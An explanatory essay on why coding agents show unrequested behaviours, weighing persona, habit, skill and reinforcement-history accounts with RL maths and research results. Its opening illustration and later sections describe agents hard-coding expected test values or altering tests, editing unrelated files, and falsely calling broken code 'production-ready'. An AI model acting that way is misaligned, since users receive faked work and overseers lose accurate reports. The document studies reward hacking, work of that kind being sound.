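# Behavioural tics in coding and tool-using AI agents: habit, skill, reinforcement history or persona?

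## What are these behaviours, and what has to be explained?

AI coding agents are language models that write and change software over many steps. They open files, run programs, read the results and try again, often without a person stepping in. They also show recurring behaviours that nobody asked for. They write code that does only what the tests check, edit more files than the task needs, call tools by reflex and repeat stock phrases. These behaviours look minor, but they bear on the question of what drives a language model's behaviour. One influential theory holds that a model behaves as it does because of the character it plays, but it is hard to think of a character who behaves like this.

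The following illustrative session combines behaviours that researchers have mostly documented one at a time. A user asks an agent to fix a small function that counts the days between two dates but comes out one day short whenever the period includes 29 February. The project has a set of tests, which are short programs that call the function and compare its answer with the right one. One test checks that 31 December 2023 and 1 March 2024 are 61 days apart, and it fails. The agent runs a web search for the number of days in February in a leap year, which the model could have answered without help. It rewrites the calculation twice, and each time a different test breaks. On the third attempt it restores the old calculation and adds two lines above it that return 61 if the dates are 31 December 2023 and 1 March 2024, with the comment "special case for leap year test". All the tests now pass,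 but the function is still one day short for any other period that includes 29 February. Before finishing, the agent renames several variables in a neighbouring file that formats invoices. It begins its closing message with "Perfect!" and describes the function as "robust and production-ready".

### How developers build a coding agent

Training starts with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict what comes next in a very large collection of documents, including books, news articles, web forums and code. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) points out that to continue a calculation correctly, a model has to have learned how to multiply, and to continue a forum argument, it has to have learned how each participant writes and what each of them wants. Pre-training produces the base model, which can already serve as a crude assistant if someone gives it the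 start of a dialogue between a user and a helpful assistant and lets it write the next reply.

Everything after that is post-training, which takes two main forms for coding agents. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce examples. *SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026) describes these examples as trajectories, each of which is the full sequence of reasoning, actions and results from one working session, usually produced by a stronger "teacher" model. The session ends in a patch, a line-by-line list of additions and deletions to the code. SERA itself is a coding agent trained with SFT alone. A model trained this way could copy a quirk from its teacher without ever being rewarded for it, which makes it harder to explain where the odd behaviours come from.

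In reinforcement learning (RL), the model learns from its own complete attempts at a task, called rollouts, rather than from examples. Training makes the higher-scoring rollouts more likely. The score usually comes from an automatic check. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, the system waits until the agent has finished, then copies the tests into the agent's workspace and runs them. The reward is 1.0 if all the tests pass and 0.0 otherwise. A rollout can involve tens to hundreds of tool calls, which are not scored individually, so a passing rollout with a pointless web search gets the same 1.0 as one without. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), which documents another coding model, warns against judging attempts by their final result, because some that pass rely on hard-coded answers or other shortcuts, while some that fail contain good searching and repair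 work.

A trained model still only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, turns it into an agent. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) describes the harness as the loop, the tools, the guardrails and the management of context. When the model writes a command in the right format, the harness runs it and adds the result to the text so far. The model continues from there, and the cycle repeats until the model issues a final action, such as submitting a patch. Every error message and failed test therefore becomes part of what the model responds to next, which matters for any explanation of its behaviour that appeals to cues.

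### The behaviours, defined

*Special-casing* means writing code that returns the values the tests expect instead of solving the general problem. Anthropic uses the term in its system card (a developer's public report on a model's testing) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Anthropic reports that the model sometimes returned the expected values directly and sometimes altered the tests to match its own output. The model typically did so after several honest attempts had failed, and it often labelled the special case in a comment, as in the illustration. Special-casing is a form of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the next generation of models, in a passage quoted on a forum by Taucher (2025), uses "hard-coding" for outputting values directly and "special-casing" for writing solutions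 that are not general enough. In practice the two overlap.

*Over-editing* means changing code that the requested fix did not require changing. Patch size is a poor measure of this, because the extra lines may be tests or documentation that a reviewer would welcome. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) instead split a successful patch into blocks, undo one block at a time and rerun the tests. They count a block as unneeded if the tests still pass without it. Because tests miss some things that developers care about, this method counts too many blocks as unneeded, so they treat the result as an upper bound.

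*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of *needless tool call*. The model may use a tool to answer a question that it could answer from its own knowledge, like the search about February, or it may call a tool that has no bearing on the problem and so yields no information. Identifying the first kind requires knowing what the model can do unaided, so Zeng and colleagues give it the same problems many times without tools. Calling such behaviour a reflex already assumes something about its cause. According to *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), either the model may be unable to tell when it needs a tool, or the information may be present inside the model but not control what it does.

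*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a *verbal tic* as a recurring expression or pattern of discourse that is only weakly tied to what the situation calls for. A high count alone is weak evidence of a tic, since technical writing has to repeat its terms. The count has to be compared with that in text that serves a similar purpose for similar readers. Wu and colleagues also want researchers to distinguish actions from words. An agent that repeats an identical tool call is doing something different from one that repeats a sentence, even if the same mechanism turns out to cause both.

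That caution applies to all four behaviours. Three of them are excesses, in which the agent does more than the task called for. Special-casing is a shortfall, because the code does less than the user wanted while appearing to do everything. The definitions give no reason to expect a single explanation for all four. The behaviours also remain current. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5*, a guide to one of its 2026 models, still lists the agent's running commentary and the scope of its work among the things users most often need to adjust.

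### Persona, habit, skill, reinforcement history

The persona account starts from pre-training, when a model learns from text to simulate characters, human or not, called personas. According to Marks and colleagues' persona selection model (PSM), post-training selects and refines one persona, the Assistant, whose traits then largely explain what the AI system does. On this view, an agent special-cases a test because the Assistant has become the kind of character who would do that.

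In psychology, a habit is a response to a cue that was present when the response was rewarded, and it persists even if the outcome loses its value. For a coding agent, the cue might be a test that has just failed for the third time. Psychologists check for habit by making the outcome worthless after training and seeing whether the response continues, a method called outcome devaluation.

A skill also runs with little deliberation, but it still serves the current goal. Looking things up before answering is good practice on most hard tasks, and an agent well trained to do it may also do it on easy ones. If a skill causes a needless search, we would expect the agent to stop searching when searching clearly gets in the way of the goal.

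Reinforcement history is the record of which responses training rewarded, in which situations and how often. Of the four explanations, it assumes the least, because it makes no claim about characters or goals inside the model. It can also underlie the others, since past rewards might explain how a model acquired a habit or how the Assistant acquired a trait. It conflicts with the persona account only where the two predict different behaviour.

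### What "no model in fiction" means

Hardly any computers in fiction rename variables unasked, though many are murderous. The phrase "no model in fiction" sums up this mismatch between the behaviours and the characters we know, and it looks like an objection to the persona account. But the phrase covers three different claims, which are not equally strong.

Marks and colleagues include real people and real AI systems, as well as fictional characters, among the personas that a model can draw on. The persona account is therefore little harmed if no fictional character does special-casing, which is probably true, since novels say little about software tests. The same claim about verbal tics is doubtful. *Antislop (2025)* compares the output of 67 models with a human baseline and finds that many of the models overuse word sequences such as "took deep breath" and "casting long shadows". These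 are familiar from popular novels. They belong to narrators more than to characters, but a model can learn to imitate a narrator too.

Taken one at a time, all four behaviours have human precedents. If they had none in the training text, that would be a serious objection. Goel and colleagues put patches by human developers through the same procedure and found roughly as much unneeded code as agents leave. People also look up things they already know. *Artificial Epanorthosis (2026)* names copywriting, motivational posts and landing pages as likely sources of a stock phrasing that language models overuse, the emphatic self-correction "not this, but that", though it grants that nobody has yet measured their influence. Some people also cheat on coding tasks, as Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short version of the theory for general readers, assumes when it asks, "What sort of person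 cheats on coding tasks?"

*No single character would do all of it together.* The objection is stronger here. The agent in the illustration fakes a result, which suggests someone careless or dishonest, but it also labels the fake in a comment, which a dishonest programmer would be unlikely to do. It checks an elementary fact and tidies a file that nobody mentioned, as an over-conscientious colleague might, and then it signs off like a salesman. One can imagine a person who does all this, but only by making up a character to fit these behaviours.

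This is the strongest of the three claims that can be defended, but it should be limited to text from before coding agents existed: no single character in that text would plausibly show all four behaviours. The limit is needed because, as Marks and colleagues note, text about earlier AI systems enters the training data of later ones. That text now presumably includes many complaints about coding agents that hard-code answers, stray into other files and praise their own work, so a model trained on it could copy all four behaviours from last year's coding agent. The claim therefore explains nothing about later models that may have learned the behaviours this way. It also rests on a judgement about which traits go together in a person, which is hard to check. Still, the persona account has to show that some trait of the Assistant connects the four behaviours, or accept that some of them have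 another source.

### What a good explanation must do

Any of the four accounts can easily be fitted to a behaviour after the event. For almost any act, one can imagine a character who would perform it or suppose that training once rewarded it. An account is useful when it predicts things that could have turned out otherwise.

One thing to explain is when the behaviour appears. Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually special-cased after repeated failures, particularly when the tests' requirements conflicted. The idea that the Assistant is a cheat does not predict this timing, because a cheat has no reason to wait. The idea that training rewarded the behaviour predicts it only if we also specify the situations in which the reward came.

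A good explanation should also predict what else changes when the behaviour changes. If special-casing comes from a character trait, training a model to do more of it should also change how the model behaves outside coding. If it is a habit, it should appear mainly when its cue is present. If it is a skill, it should change when the goal changes, even if every cue stays the same.

An explanation also has to account for what removes the behaviour. Anthropic found that special-casing became rarer when the system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request) asked for general solutions, and it later published a sample prompt that does this. This suggests that special-casing is not a stubborn habit, but the evidence is weaker than it seems, because the added instruction also changes the text the model responds to, and so changes the cue that might trigger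 a habit. Instructions can also suppress useful behaviour. In the experiments in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, prompts that discouraged tool use cut many necessary calls along with the needless ones.

An explanation can meet one of these demands and fail the next. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to put goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. The words clustered in conversations where users had selected a "Nerdy" personality, which included instructions to use playful language. This explained much of when the words appeared, but not why they also appeared without those instructions, where they increased by nearly the same proportion as training went on. OpenAI then found that the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style had tended to score answers higher when they mentioned such creatures, and that the words had also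 got into the examples used for later fine-tuning. This second explanation covers more, including the raccoons, trolls and pigeons that investigators found once they looked for related words.

The case is less clear about what removes the behaviour. OpenAI retired the personality, withdrew the reward and filtered the training data, but the published account doesn't show how much each step contributed. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it still mentioned goblins when staff tried it in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The company added an instruction to suppress these mentions.

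## How does reinforcement learning strengthen behaviour that nobody asked for?

The agent's needless search about February would not have improved its test score, but training can still make such a search more likely. This can happen because of the rule RL uses to update a model.

### The update

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given all the text so far, and one of them is drawn at random according to those probabilities. Researchers call this rule for choosing the next token the policy and write it π. The numbers inside the model that training can change are its parameters, θ. In its simplest form, the policy-gradient update changes them after a rollout as follows:

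θ ← θ + η · A · Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | hₜ)

Here yₜ is the token that the model wrote at position t, and hₜ is everything before it: the task, the model's earlier tokens and the results that its tools returned. π(yₜ | hₜ) is the probability that the model gave to that token. The gradient, ∇, is the direction of parameter change that raises the logarithm of this probability fastest, and Σₜ adds up these directions over all the model's tokens. The step size η is a small number that the developers choose. A is the advantage, which measures how much better the rollout scored than the average attempt at the same task. If A is positive, the update makes every token the model wrote in the rollout more likely after the same hₜ, and if A is negative, less likely.

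Methods differ in how they estimate A. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a second model to predict how well a rollout will go from each point onwards. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, note that this second model is expensive to train, so developers often prefer methods that do without it. The best known is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model attempts the same task several times and the attempts serve as one another's yardstick:

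Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here, rᵢ is the score of attempt i, and r is the list of scores for the whole group. The average of those scores is mean(r), and std(r) is their standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread around the average.

The position t does not appear in this second formula. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) remark formally in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that, under GRPO, the advantage of each token equals the advantage of the whole response. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) gives the same formula for models that call tools while solving mathematical problems, again with one score per rollout. In a passing attempt, the line that fixed the bug therefore gets the same credit as the search about February. The resulting changes in probability still differ in size, because a token that the model was already almost certain to write has little room to become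 more likely. PPO's second model can in principle give different tokens different credit, but the accuracy of that credit depends on the accuracy of the model's predictions.

### Eight attempts at one task

Suppose the model attempts the date function eight times. Four attempts pass all the tests and score 1, and four fail and score 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each pass has an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1 and each failure has an advantage of −1. The needless search happens to occur in three of the passes and one of the failures, so the advantages of the attempts with a search add up to 3 − 1 = +2. The four attempts without a search include one pass and three failures, and their advantages add up to −2. The update therefore makes searching more likely, even if the searches contributed nothing.

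The push also depends on how hard the task is. If only one attempt in eight passes, its advantage is +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38, so training strongly reinforces everything in the passing attempt. Liu and colleagues consider dividing by the standard deviation a bias because it gives extra weight to tasks that are very hard or very easy. If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

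A single group proves little, though. If searching has no bearing on success, the four attempts with a search are a random draw from the eight. On average, two of them pass and two fail, so the expected push is zero. A push of +2 or more still occurs in 17 of the 70 possible draws, about a quarter of the time, but a push of −2 or less occurs equally often.

Over many groups, even a slight real advantage adds up to far more than luck. Suppose the frequency of searching stays fixed. If searching doesn't affect success, the lucky and unlucky pushes typically add up to about 15 in one direction or the other after 100 groups, and to about 150 after 10,000, because random sums grow with the square root of the number of terms. If searching helps slightly, so that attempts with a search pass 52.5% of the time and attempts without one pass 47.5%, the average push is only +0.2 per group. But it always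 has the same sign, so it adds up to 20 after 100 groups and to 2,000 after 10,000.

Counting how often a phrase appears in passing and failing rollouts can mislead. An agent that writes "Perfect!" after seeing its tests pass will write it almost only in passing rollouts, so the phrase looks strongly reinforced. But if the final score comes from the same tests, success is already settled by then, and any other closing remark would have received the same positive advantage. The probabilities of all possible remarks must add up to one, so on average this shared credit leaves them unchanged. The right comparison is between rollouts that reached the same point and continued differently. It shows that the test score doesn't consistently reinforce "Perfect!", so something else must explain why the agent writes it so often.

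### How a tic can grow all the same

In the most ordinary case, the behaviour helps a little and does not lower the score. Searching before every answer rescues the occasional attempt in which the model misremembers a fact, and an all-or-nothing test score does not penalise the searches in all the other attempts. Unrequested edits could become more common in the same way if a few happen to fix a second fault. The behaviour can also spread to tasks where it does not help. Because the same parameters serve every task, searching that improves scores on hard questions can become more frequent on easy ones.

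The scorer may also reward the tic itself. Where no mechanical check exists, developers use a reward model, and training reinforces any phrase that raises its scores, whether or not the phrase helps the user. This happened when a reward for nerdy style turned out to give higher scores to mentions of goblins. It could also plausibly explain "Perfect!", if a reward model scored closing messages and rated cheerful ones higher, though this is a guess.

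Another route runs through the training objective, known as the loss, which can tilt the push even when the score is accurate. The full GRPO objective, which training tries to make as large as possible, is:

J = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|yᵢ|) Σₜ min( ρᵢₜ Aᵢ , clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ )

G is the number of attempts in the group and |yᵢ| is the number of tokens in attempt i. The ratio ρᵢₜ compares the probability of token t under the current parameters with its probability when the model wrote it. The two can differ because developers often make several updates from one batch of attempts. Clipping limits how much one batch can change a token's probability. With ε at 0.2, a token in a passing attempt is no longer reinforced once it has become 20% more likely than when the model wrote it.

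The length bias comes from the division by |yᵢ|. Each token carries a thousandth of the penalty in a failed attempt of 1,000 tokens, but only a ten-thousandth in one of 10,000. Training therefore discourages long failures less than short ones, and it favours short successes over long ones. Liu and colleagues argue that this may partly explain why the responses of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained by RL without a fine-tuning stage first, kept getting longer during training, which many had read as a sign of deeper reasoning. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, drops the division by length and by the standard deviation, and it stopped incorrect responses from growing steadily longer. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found the same tendency in a simpler training method, where a version that learned from right and wrong answers produced longer outputs than one that learned only from right answers. These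 experiments concern written answers to problems. In a coding agent, the formula implies that needless searches and rewrites would dilute the penalty in failed sessions and the reward in successful ones, so the overall effect would depend on how often the agent fails.

Drift can also become permanent. Random pushes cancel out only while the model still produces both versions of a behaviour. If chance raises the search from half of all attempts to nearly all of them, all eight attempts in a typical group will include it. The advantages in a group always sum to zero, so the search gets no net push, and there is no successful attempt without a search to reinforce. The behaviour stays because the model no longer produces the alternative. Psychologists once described something similar in pigeons that received food whatever they did.

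RL often reduces variety in this way. A common measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that pass@k tends to fall during training on mathematics. When the experimenters removed the upper clipping limit, pass@32 improved over three runs and average accuracy stayed about the same, so some of the loss of variety had not improved average accuracy.

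In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) trained a small model only on maths problems with solutions written in Python, and then applied RL. Each solution began with a docstring, a note that explains what a function does. At first the model mixed two kinds of quotation mark around these notes, but by the end it had settled on one, though the choice makes no difference to what the program computes. The experiment shows RL entrenching a coding mannerism that the score didn't measure, but it cannot separate drift from the other routes, because the model was also moving towards the style of its training data in general.

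The last way a tic can strengthen is through reuse, because developers often fine-tune a model on successful rollouts from an earlier one. In the worked example, three of the four passing attempts contain the search, so it would appear in 75% of the new training examples, up from 50% of the original attempts. Plain fine-tuning on successes includes no failed attempts to counteract this increase. OpenAI described a loop of this kind in its account of the goblins. Even a tic unrelated to success can become more common by chance over several rounds, because each round trains on a limited sample.

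### Does RL create behaviours or amplify them?

Training can strengthen a behaviour by any of these routes only if the behaviour already occurs at least occasionally. The source of those first instances matters for the persona account, in which the proposed source is pre-training.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) make the best-known case for amplification in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after RL on many attempts at the same problems. With one attempt per problem, the RL-trained models did better, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the starting models caught up and overtook them. On one set of maths problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems within 128 attempts than its RL-trained version. In a separate training run, the success rate on the training problems with one attempt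 (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) fell. Coding showed the same pattern, and there the starting model's successes are hard to dismiss as lucky guesses, since a guess will rarely pass a whole set of tests.

Yue and colleagues also examined the reasoning itself. They collected 16 responses to each of two competition problems from a base model and from its RL-trained version, then measured how likely the base model was to produce each response. The RL-trained model's responses resembled those the base model was most likely to write. The researchers concluded that RL had made existing lines of reasoning more frequent without adding new ones. Distillation, which fine-tunes a model on a stronger teacher's reasoning, did extend what the model could solve.

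This evidence is good for mathematics but weaker for coding agents. Pass@k counts solved problems, so it could miss a new mannerism that a model acquired without solving any new ones. The comparison of responses bears more directly on behaviour, but it covers only two problems. The coding models had started from versions that already had post-training, and none of the models worked through long sessions with tools. Yue and colleagues suggest that the lack of such interaction may explain the ceiling they found. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) defends the opposite view.

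Liu and colleagues put 500 maths questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and found that it already produced verbal tics such as "Aha" and "wait". R1-Zero's habit of interrupting itself with such remarks had attracted attention as a product of RL. The self-corrections were more frequent after RL, but they did not necessarily go with higher accuracy.

Most such studies share a weakness, because nobody outside the developer knows the base model's training data. Zhao and colleagues avoided this by pre-training their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, on open datasets. Three of these datasets contained worked solutions in distinct formats, two in different styles of Python code and one in ordinary prose. They then trained the models with RL, rewarding only correct answers, and tracked the format of each answer. The models quickly converged on a single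 format and largely abandoned the others. In one run, a small model that initially wrote 62% of its answers in one code format and 28% in another switched almost entirely to the second, which was more accurate.

The models usually converged on the more accurate format, but there were exceptions. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of the first format in pre-training, the model started from a similar mix of answers but converged on that format instead, although its answers in the other format were more accurate. Overall accuracy fell. The billion-parameter models tended to end up answering in prose, even where prose had been the rarest format at the start. So RL amplified formats the models had learned in pre-training, but neither frequency nor accuracy alone predicted which one.

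Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested rewards that did not favour correct answers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model that initially solved 49.4% of the MATH-500 problem set. Rewarding correct answers raised its score by 29.1 percentage points, rewarding particular incorrect answers raised it by 24.1, and rewarding answers at random raised it by 21.4. Before this training, the model wrote Python code in 65% of its answers and then wrote the supposed output itself, because it could not run the code. With random rewards, the share of such answers peaked at 95.6%. Most Llama and OLMo models gained little or nothing from spurious rewards, or got worse.

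This seems to contradict the eight-rollout example, because a coin toss is unrelated to any behaviour, so its expected push is zero. In a February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping. With the clipping limit ε at 0.2, one batch can raise a token's probability from 50% to 60%, but only from 1% to 1.2%, which favours whatever the model already tends to do. When they turned clipping off, random rewards no longer reliably increased the use of code, and the results varied from run to run. Chen and colleagues dispute this explanation. They calculate that the clipping bias is too small to provide a learning signal, although it makes the model's output less varied, and they report similar gains in other model families. In their view, random rewards do less damage to a strong model because it gives fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance.

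The model may also have already seen the test problems. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Training might then bring out remembered answers, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) claims to have found network layers involved in the switch to recalling them. The review considers the question open because the competing studies used different models, prompts and clipping settings.

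Newer experiments make it unlikely that memory is the whole explanation. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used synthetic arithmetic problems and saved versions of one OLMo model from different stages of its development. They trained an earlier and a slightly later version on the same rollouts with the same random rewards, 16 times each. On rollouts from the earlier version, the earlier version gained an average of 0.6 points and the later version gained 4.5. On rollouts from the later version, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7 points respectively. The effect of the same training therefore depended on what the model had learned before RL.

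Results varied widely between runs. In the condition with an average gain of 4.5 points, the best run raised the model's score from 13.5% to 80%. We would expect results like these if the model drifted and occasionally settled on a useful behaviour. The average gain may also be partly due to the low starting score, which had far more room to rise than to fall.

The dispute over Qwen is mostly about why accuracy rose, but the rise in pretend Python matters more for tics. It shows that a common behaviour can become nearly universal under a reward that has nothing to do with it. When Shao and colleagues rewarded correct answers, the use of code first rose and then gradually declined as the model got better at reasoning in prose. Qwen2.5-7B, a related general-purpose model, used code in 92.2% of its answers and did worse when it did so, and accurate rewards reduced its use of code. We should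 therefore expect RL with an accurate score to remove tics that lower the score and to leave those that barely affect it.

### What this means for the persona account

If RL mostly amplifies existing behaviour, the persona account gains some support, because that behaviour comes from the same text as the personas. Marks and colleagues rely on a version of this point. But the behaviours that grew in these experiments were a solution format, a quotation mark and a way of doing sums, all much smaller than a character. *Echo Chamber* comes closest to persona selection. Its three datasets contained solutions written by different language models, each in its own format, and RL settled on one format and then refined it. Nobody tested whether anything like a personality came along with the format. Amplification is compatible with the persona account, but reinforcement history alone predicts it just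 as well.

If RL creates new behaviours, the persona account is harder to defend, because a behaviour with no precedent in the training text cannot have come from a character the model learned from that text. Defenders could reply that the Assistant acquired a new trait during RL, but then the trait should also show up in other situations.

In practice the two are hard to separate. A behaviour that occurs once in a million attempts will almost certainly be missing from a sample of 256, yet training could make it common in small steps, each of which amplifies something already present. RL can also join familiar moves into an unfamiliar sequence, such as the labelled special case in the illustration, which consists entirely of ordinary pieces of code. Current behaviour is also a poor guide to what training can bring out. Mao and colleagues found two versions of the OLMo model that both solved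 3.5% of the arithmetic problems. After the same RL with accurate rewards, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other 55%.

### Does the reward become the model's goal?

The formulas used in reinforcement learning don't imply that an agent trained to pass tests wants to pass tests. The reward enters the update as a number that determines how far to move the parameters and in which direction, and the model doesn't ever need to see it. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, made this argument in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022). He argued that reward strengthens the computations that led to the rewarded action, and that whether a system ends up pursuing reward depends on what those computations were.

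Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris (2025), in *The Behavioral Selection Model for Predicting AI Motivations*, describe reinforcement as a kind of selection. A pattern of computation inside the model gains influence if it causes behaviour that leads training to reinforce that pattern. A concern for the task, a concern for the score, or a patchwork of narrower drives that happens to work can all cause the same high-scoring behaviour. When they cause the same behaviour in training, we cannot tell from the rewards which one the model has.

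Turner argues only that we can't infer a model's goal from its training signal, so selection could still produce a model that pursues reward. Pre-training data includes text about RL, which makes the idea of a score available to language models. Across a wide range of training tasks, a model that worked out what the grader checks and did exactly that would succeed almost everywhere, while a narrow reflex would fail whenever the task changed. More RL on more varied tasks should then favour the pursuit of reward, which Mallen and Shlegeris count among the possible outcomes. I think this refutes the claim that reward never becomes a goal, but Turner's argument doesn't need that claim.

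Pursuit of reward explains some of the four behaviours better than others. An agent that cared about its score would have a clear reason to special-case a test after honest attempts had failed, but no such reason to rename variables in a neighbouring file unless some part of its training had scored tidiness. Unrewarded renaming looks more like a response that training strengthened or failed to remove. Special-casing fits either explanation, and outcome devaluation is one way to tell them apart.

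## What does the persona account say about behaviour that resembles no character?

Where rewards don't determine an agent's drives, the persona selection model (PSM) narrows the possibilities. If training works mainly on characters the model can already write, the agent will most likely have the drives of a recognisable character. Behaviour that resembles no character is therefore a good test of the theory.

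### The claim

Marks and colleagues start from the idea that pre-training gives the model a probability distribution over personas, including many guesses about whether the Assistant is helpful, rude or manipulative. Each post-training example is evidence about the Assistant. If the Assistant gives response y to input x, training adds weight to the guesses that predicted y and takes it from those that predicted the opposite. The result is still a distribution, so the Assistant's persona can vary with chance and the conversation so far. On this view, we should predict what the AI system will do by asking what the Assistant, as the trained model represents it, would do.

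Marks and colleagues don't claim that this idea is new. Jacob Andreas argued in 2022 that a model trained on many authors' text learns to infer the beliefs and goals of whoever is writing. That same year janus, a pseudonymous writer, described language models as simulators and distinguished the simulator from the characters it simulates. Murray Shanahan and colleagues (2023) described chatbots as role-playing. In 2025 nostalgebraist, another pseudonymous writer, argued that developers had left the Assistant's character largely blank and the model had to fill it in. *LLMs roleplay characters* similarly criticises every major AI company except Anthropic for wanting a cheerful, friendly and helpful Assistant but leaving the base model to work out what kind of person acts like that.

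### Training examples as evidence about a character

The update resembles Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

P(c | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, c) · P(c)

Here c is a possible character and P(c) is its weight before the training example. P(y | x, c) is the probability that this character gives response y to input x. The character's new weight is the product of the two, rescaled so that all the weights add up to one.

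Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained a model to use archaic names for birds. The model then answered unrelated questions as if it were living in the 19th century, and claimed that the United States had 38 states. A 19th-century writer is much more likely than a modern one to use the old names, so the training makes the model more likely to write as such a person would, and to express that person's other beliefs.

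We can apply the same reasoning to tics, using invented numbers. Suppose the model gives 90% of the weight to a careful programmer and 10% to a corner-cutter. After three failed attempts, the careful programmer would special-case the test 1% of the time and the corner-cutter 20% of the time. One example of special-casing leaves the careful programmer with 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and the corner-cutter with 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, which raises the corner-cutter's share of the weight to 69%. Now suppose the example instead shows unrequested renaming, which the careful programmer does 5% of the time and the corner-cutter 4%. The corner-cutter's share then falls only from 10% to about 8%.

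PSM therefore predicts that training in a tic will change the Assistant broadly if the tic is typical of one sort of person, but will change little else if all sorts of people share it.

### Odd mistakes and a wrong "No"

Language models make some mistakes that people rarely make. Marks and colleagues mention models that can do advanced mathematics but state that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, or miscount the letter R in "strawberry". They compare these mistakes with a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may want the character to be wrong or may not know any better, but is writing a character in both cases. Similarly, if a model doesn't know how many Rs there are, it can't write an Assistant who does. If the author had instead chosen the digits to send readers a coded message, the line would serve a purpose outside the story. Marks and colleagues see no such purpose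 in the typical odd mistake.

Their harder example is Claude Haiku 4.5's answer to the question "Is 3 + 5 = 8?" The model checks the sum in its reasoning and finds it correct, but its answer begins with "No" and calls the equation incorrect, then reverses itself and apologises for the confusion. People seldom contradict themselves like this about simple facts. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model has conflicting beliefs that the Assistant says "No" to simple yes-or-no sums, perhaps because they look like trick questions, and that the Assistant is helpful and knowledgeable. On this account, the model is like an actor who tries to play a believable character but fails because the stage directions are inconsistent.

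Ignorance can't explain this, because the model had just got the sum right. The remaining explanation is the conflicting directions, but one of these only restates the observed bias as a belief about a character. A simpler explanation is that questions of this form trigger "No" and the rest of the answer corrects it, so the "No" could be a reflex even though the apology sounds like a person.

### Can bad acting explain a tic?

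According to Marks and colleagues, PSM predicts that a model will have human-like intentions, but the model's abilities limit how well it can carry them out. Bad acting is therefore a fair explanation when the model could not have done better. Such failures should become rarer as models improve, and a simple instruction should not fix them.

By that standard, most tics are not bad acting. An agent needs no skill to leave a variable's name alone or to omit "Perfect!". Limited ability can explain why an agent's honest attempts at a fix failed, but not why it then faked a pass instead of reporting the failure. Special-casing also became rarer when the model was asked to avoid it, which would be odd if the model were incapable of anything else. Limited ability is a better explanation for needless searches. A model that can't judge which facts it can recall correctly would search too often even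 while playing a careful assistant, though its searches should then cluster around facts it is unsure of.

The idea of inconsistent stage directions covers more cases. Perhaps the Assistant is someone who never gives up and always finishes, and hard-coding the answer satisfies both directions. But anyone can invent such a pair for any behaviour, so to test the claim, researchers would have to identify the two directions in advance from the training data or the reward, then remove one and see whether the tic disappears. Marks and colleagues accept that behaviour extremely unlike that of any person or character would count against PSM. But unless the theory limits what counts as bad acting, no behaviour could count against it, because human-like behaviour would support it and everything else would be bad acting.

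A reader raised a broader form of this worry in a comment on the post, arguing that PSM could have explained most of its supporting results just as well if they had come out the other way. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, so PSM could also have explained a model that stayed harmless after training on such code. An author replied that PSM requires the training to make malice more likely than it was before, even if it stays rare. This is a good answer because that increase could have failed to appear. The reader also conceded that the bird names were harder to explain away. Neither the reply nor the bird names help with a tic unless someone first says which other behaviours should change with it.

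### "The Assistant knows how to do this"

A coding agent has to write its tool calls in an exact format, and it usually gets the format right. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that no persona from pre-training knows Anthropic's format and that the model learns it in post-training. In PSM's terms, the model learns that the Assistant knows how to use the format.

Selection alone cannot produce this result, because under Bayes' rule a character that starts with zero weight keeps zero weight, however strong the evidence. If no available character knows the format, post-training has to add the knowledge to one of them. PSM allows for this, since in its account post-training both selects and refines the Assistant. Treating a new ability as an addition to an existing character is also reasonable, because a person who learns a new employer's forms remains the same person.

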